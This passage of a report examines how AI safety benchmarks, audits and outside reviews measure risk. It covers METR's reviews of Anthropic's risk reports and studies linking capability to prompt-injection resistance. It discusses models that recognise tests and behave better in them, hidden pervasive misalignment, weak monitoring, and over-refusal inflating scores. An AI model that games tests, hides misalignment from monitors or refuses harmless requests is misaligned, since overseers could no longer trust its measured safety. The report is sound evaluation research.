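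How a benchmark is graded also matters. Benchmarks that use another AI model to grade free-form answers resembled one another more than benchmarks of the same concept did. Two seemingly independent safety scores may therefore agree partly because they come from the same type of grader.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied four tests of AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

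F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The link with capability also depended on the metric. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test, but the correlation was only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly labeled safe.

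AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the tests, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89), but it was near the bottom on resisting hidden malicious instructions and on recognising safe records. It was also among the weakest on GPQA, so some of its apparent safety may be incompetence. Many tests can't detect this, since 24 of the 40 agent benchmarks reviewed in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) measure only safety, not whether the agent is useful.

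Still, AgentHarm measures more than incompetence. Wang and colleagues compared it with a separate jailbreak test after statistically removing the part of both rankings that general knowledge could predict. The remaining correlation across 19 models was 0.72, which is good evidence that the tests capture a real difference between models that knowledge doesn't explain. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so this result doesn't extend to safety in general.

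Small samples can mislead here too. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

### The four sets in the lab index

The index uses two collections from Stanford, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, as well as TrustLLM and the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. Meta's model had no results on any of them. The other eight companies' models scored as follows.

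| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Dashboard risk score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
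| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

The rank correlations between these scores, with the dashboard's ranking reversed, range from 0.47 to 0.77 and average 0.67. Much of this apparent agreement comes from Mistral, which is last on all four. Without Mistral, the average falls to 0.49, and the correlation between the two Stanford collections falls from 0.47 to 0.20.

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced *HELM Safety* to standardise safety testing. The benchmark averages scores from five tests, and its coverage has grown from 24 models to 81. Stanford AIMS, a website that publishes question-by-question results, marks all five tests as saturated on its pages for *BBQ*, *HarmBench*, *Anthropic Red Team*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *XSTest*. Saturation normally means that the best models have little room left to improve. Weaker models can still do badly; for example, a Mistral model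 scored 0.47 on HarmBench.

The Future of Life Institute describes HarmBench as a test of resistance to jailbreaks. That describes the original, but according to Stanford AIMS, HELM's version sends each harmful request directly and omits the original's 16 attack methods. A model could score 0.99 by refusing direct requests and still comply when someone uses a jailbreak. Ren and colleagues tested direct HarmBench requests and found a weak correlation with capability (−18.2%) for their chat models. So this part of HELM Safety probably isn't a proxy for capability, but it measures something narrower than the index describes.

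BBQ is the part most likely to reward capability, because HELM scores it by accuracy. Google's model scored 0.00 on it and Mistral's 0.14, both far below the roughly 0.33 expected from guessing among three answers. A problem with the format of the answers is a more likely explanation than extreme prejudice. Google's published average leaves out its zero. Including it would lower the average to 0.70 and move Google from joint fourth to seventh. Mistral's average includes its 0.14, and leaving that out would raise the average from 0.67 to 0.81, about level with DeepSeek and Z.ai.

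AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies. None of the requests is harmless, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Z.ai's model is first on AIR-Bench but sixth on HELM Safety, partly because it scored 0.46 on XSTest, which includes innocent questions that sound dangerous. Excessive refusal can't be the whole explanation, since the model was only average at refusing HarmBench's requests.

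TrustLLM combines more than 30 datasets under six headings. Ren and colleagues found that scores on some benchmarks in three of these areas, truthfulness, ethics and robustness, closely followed capability. Direct measurement is needed to show whether TrustLLM's totals do the same for current models. Seven of the eight companies also have totals between 0.57 and 0.62, so the totals hardly separate them.

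The Center for AI Safety's dashboard is the most likely to have been designed with this problem in mind, since the Center's researchers led the *Safetywashing* paper. The Future of Life Institute cites that paper when it says the dashboard's six tests have a low correlation with capability. But only one of the six, MACHIAVELLI, is in the paper. The dashboard uses MACHIAVELLI's measure of deception, while *Safetywashing* reports its measures of harm to others, power-seeking and ethical violations, all of which were worse in more capable chat models.

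One of the other five, miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam, could easily improve with capability. The exam is a set of very hard academic questions. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence for every answer. If it gets 20% of the questions right, its calibration error is 75 points. If a later version gets 50% right and still gives 95% confidence, the error falls to 45. The later version would look safer only because it answered more questions correctly.

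The dashboard's overall risk ranking does, however, differ from its capability ranking. When it launched in late 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on capability but ninth on risk, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on capability and was the safest. Missing results are a more immediate problem. Alibaba's model has no score for Agent Red Teaming, a test of resistance to attacks, so its average covers only the other five tests. If it had scored 90 on that test, about the same as DeepSeek's and Mistral's models, its average would have worsened from 56.3 to 61.9, moving it from fifth to seventh.

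Because the index's experts choose their own weights, outsiders can't tell how much a faulty BBQ score affected a grade. Mechanically averaging the four sets would mix safety with reasoning, readiness to refuse and academic knowledge, in proportions nobody chose. A single zero or missing test, like Google's and Alibaba's, could also distort the rating. The separate results are more informative. A company that wants an agent to read customers' emails should look first at how well each model resists malicious instructions hidden in text, and could reasonably ignore its BBQ score.

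## What do audits and certificates check?

A benchmark tests a model, but harm also depends on the organisation around it: who decides on a release, what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm, and whether anyone will switch off a profitable agent. Auditors can examine these things, but how useful their findings are for judging safety depends on what they set out to establish.

Suppose the bank whose agents approve payments now has a written procedure for shutting an agent down. An auditor could ask whether the procedure exists, whether staff follow it, or whether it reduces harm. To check that it exists, the auditor needs a copy of the document. To check that staff follow it, the auditor needs shift records, interviews and preferably an unannounced overnight drill. To check whether it reduces harm, the auditor needs to compare, for instance, customers' losses before and after the bank introduced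 the procedure, or losses at similar banks with and without one.

Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the next. Staff may ignore a good procedure or follow a bad one exactly. If three managers must sign before anyone can stop an agent, following the procedure perfectly could make the losses worse. Money helps most with creating procedures and less with getting staff to follow them, which may depend on whether one employee on the night shift dares to act. Ratings that use only published frameworks, such as SaferAI's, can check only whether procedures exist.

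### What the schemes require

| Scheme | Does a process exist? | Do people follow it? | Does it reduce harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certifier checks | The certifier samples records | The company evaluates this itself |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The company judges | The company judges | The company judges |
| EU Code of Practice | The company reports to the EU's AI Office | The company assesses itself and reports | Incident reports give some evidence |
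| California's SB 53 | The public can read the framework | The law requires it, but no auditor checks | Reports of the gravest incidents give some evidence |
| AI Assurance Levels (proposed) | An outside auditor checks | An outside auditor checks | The auditor assesses risk rather than measuring harm |

ISO/IEC 42001 has the most developed check of adherence among the schemes already in use. The standard requires an organisation to run internal audits of whether its AI management system is "effectively implemented and maintained". An outside certifier then looks at a sample of the records, and normally returns every year. If the bank's own rules call for a shutdown drill every quarter and the bank has no record of one, the certifier should notice.

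The standard also requires an organisation to assess how its AI could affect people and to evaluate whether its management system is working. But the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, decides which parts of the business the certificate covers, and can leave out any of the listed controls if it justifies the omission. Two banks that accept very different levels of risk can therefore both earn the certificate, and neither has to show that it freezes fewer accounts by mistake than before.

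NIST's voluntary framework has no certifier, but some of its wording is demanding. Under one item, mechanisms to deactivate a misbehaving system should be "in place and applied", which covers both whether they exist and whether they are used. A company that says it "follows NIST" has usually reached that verdict itself, so a buyer would need to ask who checked. When NIST released the framework in 2023, it deferred measuring whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

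The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, for the most capable models, requires a developer to write a safety framework and to assess at least once a year whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. Separating those two judgements is sensible, but the company makes both itself and sends the result to the AI Office. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test models, with exceptions, including one for companies that have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

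The Code's rules on serious incidents come closer to measuring effects. For example, a developer that learns its model was involved in someone's death has ten days to make a first report. Such reports could eventually show which practices are associated with fewer incidents, if companies notice the incidents and someone also records how much people use each model.

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework therefore breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't require an independent audit, so the attorney general may have to rely on whistleblowers or news reports to learn of a violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but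 the definition covers only grave events, such as deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and not errors like a wrongly frozen bank account.

In January 2026, former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that wants outside auditors to see much more than they do now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited system audits to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the company. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI in general. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, that level roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, while the highest would be "treaty-grade".

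Auditors at these levels would look beyond released products to how a company uses AI internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in a conversation for the legal website Lawfare, also discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A company could similarly give auditors a more cautious model than it gives customers, and an auditor who visits only once is unlikely to detect this.

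An assurance level indicates how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's findings, whatever they are. The most thorough audit might show that a company is dangerous, but a rubric that awarded four points for a level 4 audit and one for a level 1 audit would still reward that company for the audit's thoroughness. It would also favour rich companies, which can more easily afford to host auditors all year.

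### One review of one risk report

A review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, shows what an outside assessor can establish from limited access. METR reviewed a report that Anthropic published in August 2026 on catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the report as 186 pages covering three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February. In August it raised the rating to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

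Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its "low" risk rating on eight claims. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and it thinks severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model is misaligned only in certain contexts, safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) will probably prevent a catastrophe. But if a model is secretly misaligned in all contexts, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent one.

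Anthropic concludes that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but each of its four arguments supports a weaker claim. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and given its tests of the current ones, and "somewhat unlikely" given two arguments about training. Together, the four arguments can justify the stronger conclusion if they are at least partly independent, but not if the same problem could undermine them all. Anthropic lists one possible problem of this kind among its limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

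Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They could examine Anthropic's reasoning closely, but for this review they didn't use their own tests or the company's raw records.

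Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They reached this view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. A simplified calculation shows why the reason matters. Let

risk = m × k × f

where m is the probability that a model is dangerously misaligned, k is the probability that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and f is the probability that the safeguards fail. With invented values of m = 0.2, k = 0.01 and f = 0.5, the risk is 0.1%. These safeguards fail half the time, and the risk is small only because the model isn't able to do much. If a later model raises k to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 3%. To get back to 0.1%, the company would need safeguards that fail one time in 60.

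A finding of low risk that depends on k therefore stops being valid as the company's models improve. In the terms used above for safety margins, the requirement was still low in July, and the finding doesn't show that Anthropic had more safeguards than it needed.

Jurkovic and colleagues also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. They could still agree that the risk was low. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and the model then passes its alignment tests. If 99% of well-behaved models and 90% of misaligned ones would pass, the assessor should lower the estimate only to about 9%. If only 10% of misaligned models would pass, the estimate should fall to about 1%. An assessor who doesn't know what share of misaligned models would pass therefore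 can't tell how much a pass should lower the estimate.

The withheld examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the published report could not have found this out, which is a strong argument for giving assessors access to private material, even when they get little else.

Earlier in the year, METR reached a similarly divided verdict on a different risk, that a model might automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about their use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion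 based on the report alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model wasn't capable of the work.

For another METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data as well as the unpublished version of the August report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The wider access may have helped METR reach such a specific finding, although the comparison is imperfect because the two autumn reviews covered different dangers.

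A rubric could easily leave out these divided verdicts. A company would get full marks for "an outside reviewer agreed with the company's risk rating" but none for "an outside reviewer found the company's evidence adequate". The first indicator is also easier to satisfy when models are weak, so a company could get credit for good safety practice that the reviewer never found.

Anthropic's response to METR's work has mostly concerned documents and access. After receiving the May review, Anthropic planned changes to the February report, and METR prepared a second version of the review to cover them. Anthropic's feedback on the October review led to minor changes, mostly in wording, and did not alter the conclusions. In an announcement about independent evaluators, Anthropic described wider access than the October reviewers had received, and METR expects future reviews to have different terms.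 Better access will help METR find weaknesses in the monitoring, but Anthropic still has to fix them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. The agreement originally had no dates. In December the companies accepted some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

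| By | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and to try to convene independent directors who will check compliance |

All five concern only whether something exists or has happened. By February, an outsider could confirm that a company has a team, an auditor, a plan and some standards, and perhaps that a committee has met. The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably use, which is an odd order. Those standards are internal, so a company with undemanding ones will be easier to audit. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

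The audits could later establish more than this. Computer security auditors already offer two kinds of report on a company's controls, under a scheme called SOC 2. For a Type 1 report, they assess whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, they assess whether the controls worked as intended over a period, often six months or a year. If the Accord's auditors produced something like a Type 2 report, it would be good evidence of adherence. It would not establish whether the controls reduce harm, and none of the five deadlines requires anyone to find out.

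The agreement does have an independent board committee oversee the auditors and receive their reports, according to Sina Finance's *白宫人工智能协议* (2026), a Chinese news item on the text. This is better than having them report to the managers whose work they are checking. But directors still owe their duties to the company, and a buyer or an insurer gains little from a report that only they read. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. If that board could read the audits, at least one group outside the companies would see them.

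Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the agreement as a path to self-regulation but notes that questions remain. Two people from the auditing business are more worried about the auditors. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors.

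Their concern is sound, even though both work for firms that could gain from stricter rules, and Schellman, which Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance. If a company can satisfy the Accord with either an auditor who spends six months interviewing engineers or one who reads the policies in two weeks, the second will be cheaper and less likely to find anything embarrassing.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

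Auditors, like outside testers, may go easy on a company that pays them. AVERI tries to avoid this by taking no cash from frontier developers, though it accepts free credits for using their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). By its launch it had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, whose interest differs from a developer's because an insurer loses money if an auditor is too lenient. The Decoder reports that employees of leading AI companies have also donated. Brundage sees this as a sign that insiders want more accountability, but some of those employees presumably also own shares in companies that AVERI hopes to see audited.

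Scope can matter as much as money, because a company that chooses what the auditor looks at can steer the audit towards its strengths, even if every finding is honest. The October review covered one section of one document that Anthropic had written, so its reviewers mostly assessed an argument that Anthropic had framed. METR took more of the initiative in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But METR lists as a limitation that a company could have left the pilot without any public notice. This protects companies from embarrassment, but it also means readers can't assume that the listed participants are all the companies METR approached.

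METR's right to publish differed between its two autumn reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it. It did neither, even though the review was highly critical, which is some evidence of good faith. For the November review, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing parts. This arrangement protects trade secrets and still lets METR tell readers when something important is missing.

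Personal ties are harder to regulate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works alongside some of them in a shared research centre. Gyges argues that METR is too small and not independent enough to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. The essay responds to a September proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

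The October review is evidence against the suspicion that METR goes easy on Anthropic, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to have called the report far from adequate. But METR still can only report that the monitoring is weak, whereas a bank's supervisors have legal authority to order changes. Closer access also makes the tension worse, because evaluators who spend every day at a company will see more of its failings but also make more friends there.

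### When the audit changes what it measures

Gasser and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic difficulty, arguing that AI measurement affects what it measures. A company that expects an audit reorganises itself around what the auditor will ask. If the auditor asks for an incident log, the company starts one. If the auditor also treats a high number of entries as a bad sign, staff may stop recording minor incidents. The count then falls, but customers are no better off. Over time, people may come to use "safe" to mean whatever the audit covers.

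An audit's influence on behaviour can be useful. A small hospital with one X-ray program might write down its checking routine only because a certifier is coming, and the document would help the next radiologist it hires. But an audit that works by changing behaviour needs a different kind of validation from one that only measures it. Companies prepare for the audit, so good scores alone don't validate it. Someone also has to check whether the preparation changed things the auditor didn't ask about.

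Defenders of process audits rightly reply that outcomes are sometimes too rare to measure. If every company has the same chance of causing a catastrophe each year, showing with 95% confidence that this chance is below 1% takes about 300 company-years without a catastrophe, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The six companies in the Accord would need 50 years, which is too long to wait, and their models would have to stay much the same throughout. Checking that a company has safeguards and uses them is a necessary first step, and without an incident log there would be no outcomes to study.

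The reply is much weaker for common harms. A large bank may wrongly freeze accounts every week, so within months an auditor could compare the rates before and after a new control. Other industries have had certificates for long enough to compare accidents at certified firms with accidents at their uncertified competitors.

An auditor can test even a safeguard against catastrophe without waiting for a catastrophe to happen. To test monitoring, the auditor could plant 200 harmful actions among an agent's ordinary work, without telling the staff who monitor it, and count how many the staff catch. If they caught 150, the detection rate would be 75%, plus or minus about six percentage points. A real misaligned model might choose subtler actions than the auditor did, so the detection rate for its actions could be lower. But the test would measure how well the safeguard itself works, which the October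 reviewers could not do from a document.

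## Are more capable models and developers safer?

An auditor can measure a safeguard directly by planting harmful actions in an agent's work, but few buyers can order such a test. Most know little more than that a model is among the strongest on the market, or that its developer is rich and well staffed. If capability usually comes with safety, a rubric that rewards capability is a rough but usable shortcut. How well the shortcut works in the scoring model above depends on r, the correlation between capability and safety. Most of the evidence on r compares AI models, and less of it compares developers.

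### Why capability might bring safety

Many harmful failures are plain mistakes. An agent that refunds the wrong amount has usually misread something or miscalculated, and a better model should do this less often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In simulated customer service, the most capable models from each developer were best at following rules about checking identities and charging the right amount. Recent models were also better calibrated, which makes their stated confidence more useful for deciding which answers to check.

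A model may also need a minimum level of ability before it can resist tampering at all. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 models, many of them old and small, on tasks that they had to learn from examples in the prompt. Models that got less than 70% right with normal prompts had almost no resistance to tampered ones. Above that threshold, resistance tended to rise with the model's capacity, although a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 7-billion-parameter one.

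Rich developers can also afford stronger safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the later one's. The institute attributes such differences mostly to the effort and resources companies put into defences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, runs to more than 300 pages and includes tests by the institute, METR and other outsiders, which a small start-up could hardly match.

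Taken to its limit, this argument makes separate safety measurements pointless, because a model that never makes mistakes never makes dangerous ones. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfectly accurate model but point out that current models are far from perfect, and that equally accurate models can differ in reliability. Their measure of consistency shows how. If p is an agent's chance of success on a task, then

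consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One always succeeds on the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.64. A company can avoid giving the first agent the task it always fails, but the second might fail on any task.

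Greater capability can reduce consistency. If a model's chance of completing a hard task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. They suggest this is because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Overall reliability, which they calculate from consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases.

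The limiting argument also covers only mistakes. A flawless model that agreed to help a fraudster would help flawlessly.

### How strong is the link?

Deliberate attacks are a harder test than ordinary errors because attackers look for whatever the developer missed. Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, has run two large public competitions in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later one, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other models in between.

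Models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, resisted attacks slightly better. The correlation between a model's score and the attackers' success rate was −0.31 (p = 0.3). If there were no link, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

This result doesn't rule out a link either. If the 13 models were a random sample, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29, and only an observed correlation stronger than about 0.55 would have been statistically significant. Comparing individual models is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, both score around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than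 its raw capability.

The earlier competition, in March and April 2025, drew about 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more capable models tended somewhat to resist attacks better, but that resistance had little consistent link to capability, size or the amount of computing used for reasoning. For example, GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its resistance to attack did not improve in proportion.

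The AI Security Institute also says that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. It reports an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in resistance. This figure is not separate evidence, because the institute took its data from the 2025 competition, which it had sponsored. The three publications are therefore based on two sets of results. Readers could easily miscount them, because an R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.31, the same as in the later competition.

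A correlation of 0.31 is a weak guide for a buyer, about as weak as the rubric in the simple scoring model. Under the same assumptions, the more capable of two randomly chosen models will resist attacks better about 60% of the time.

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) found a stronger link in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. They tested 34 models on 210 attacks, selected from more than 194,000 submitted by the public, and reported a "clear correlation" between security and an index of how well models work as agents. They think more capable models follow instructions better, so they are less likely to confuse an outsider's instructions with legitimate ones. The index is probably closer to the relevant ability than a science test is. The sample also included some very small models, and a wide range of capability tends to strengthen a correlation. Even so, the two most capable models ranked only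 eighth and 14th on security.

Besides attacks, agents face outdated policies, incomplete requests and wrong descriptions of their tools. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced such faults into two sets of 25 tasks and measured what share of its normal score each of ten current models lost. One set, APEX-Agents, consists of work in banking, consulting and law, and the other, Toolathlon, involves using many different software applications.

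When there were faults, the three most capable models lost on average less than half as much of their score as the others. Across all ten models, though, the link between capability and score loss was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on the capability index, but on the professional tasks Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6%. Flash ranked first of the ten models when there were no faults and seventh when there were. In 27 of the 30 Flash failures that Xu and colleagues examined, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong.

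The table below puts these results side by side. The correlations for Xu and colleagues are calculated from their published scores.

| Study | Models | Measure of capability | Measure of safety | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 | GPQA Diamond | Attackers' success rate | r = −0.31, p = 0.3 |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, with the AI Security Institute's calculation | 22 in the competition, 19 in a follow-up test | GPQA | Success rate of selected attacks | R² = 0.097 |
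| Bazinska and colleagues | 34 | Index of ability as an agent | Vulnerability to 210 attacks | "Clear", but the top two rank eighth and 14th |
| Xu and colleagues, professional tasks | 10 | General capability index | Share of score kept despite faults | Rank correlation 0.30, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues, software tasks | 10 | General capability index | Share of score kept despite faults | Rank correlation 0.36, not significant |

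Capability correlated negatively with attackers' success and positively with the share of score kept, so more capable models did better in all the results, though most of the correlations are weak. As with the safety benchmarks, part of the link may come from the extra safety work that goes into newer models.

Robustness also doesn't carry over well from one kind of work to another. The correlation between the ten models' robustness rankings on Xu and colleagues' two sets of tasks is only about 0.05. Noise may partly explain this low correlation, because each model attempted each normal task only once, and a single success on the software tasks changed a model's normal score by four percentage points. Even so, a law firm would be unwise to choose a model because it had coped well with faulty software tools.

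### Within a family of models

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in training. In the later Gray Swan competition, attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. This order matches the models' capability, with Opus the largest and most capable. The true gap may be larger, because Haiku could reason before it acted and the other two could not, and Bazinska and colleagues found that reasoning improves most models' security.

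In their own test, however, Haiku 4.5 was the most secure model, ahead of Sonnet 4.5. They also compared larger and smaller versions of models from several developers. Without reasoning, the larger versions had no significant advantage and were sometimes worse. With reasoning, the larger versions did modestly better, mostly when compared with a very small model. Larger Claude models did have an advantage in the competition, but it may not hold for other kinds of attack.

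The same doubt applies to models built only for safety. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten models that screen requests and answers for harmful content. In two families, ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard, the smaller version did better than the larger one, possibly because larger models memorise familiar test questions without learning to recognise new dangers.

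A single strong model can also do well on some safety tests and less well on others. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained when it published the system card in June, and it had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark of resistance to attacks. But it did slightly worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in tests of general behaviour. When asked to help with malicious programming, it refused 90% of the time, compared with 95% for Mythos Preview and 77% for the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

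Mythos 5 did worse on long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic judged 54% of its responses appropriate, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview and 74% for Sonnet 4.6. These figures have margins of error of 9 to 14 percentage points, so the drop from Mythos Preview could be due to chance. But Anthropic's policy experts also thought Mythos 5 handled these conversations slightly worse overall.

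Capability can also make good results harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 often recognises when it is being tested, and doesn't always say so. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use. If stronger models do this more, their measured safety will rise faster than their actual safety.

### What developers add

Anthropic largely fixed the self-harm problem in its own app without retraining the model. It changed the standing instructions that the app gives to Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time without the instructions and 96% of the time with them, though its capability was the same in both cases. Companies that build their own products on the model don't automatically get these instructions, so their users may be getting appropriate responses only 58% of the time.

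*SecureGARD* (2026) separates the effect of the model from that of the safeguard more formally. It tests a control system, also called SecureGARD, that supervises how an agent uses its tools. The researchers kept the control system and the attacks the same and changed only the model inside the agent. None of the recorded attacks succeeded with any of the five models, but the share of legitimate work that the agents completed under attack ranged from 28% to 70%. In this experiment, the model's capability determined the agent's usefulness but not its security, which came from the safeguard.

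A defence that stops every attack in a fixed set can still fail against other attacks. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapted their methods have beaten other defences with the same perfect record. Still, the experiment shows that a developer with a weaker model can have a more secure product than one with a stronger model and no such defence.

This also limits the argument from wealth. A rich developer can afford good safeguards, but it still has to choose to build them and use them on a given product. Google is one of the richest companies in AI, yet its Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to attack in the later competition. When the researchers tried a selection of successful attacks on both that model and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 45% worked against the older model and 16% against the newer one. Google was rich when it released both, so its wealth can't explain the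 difference.

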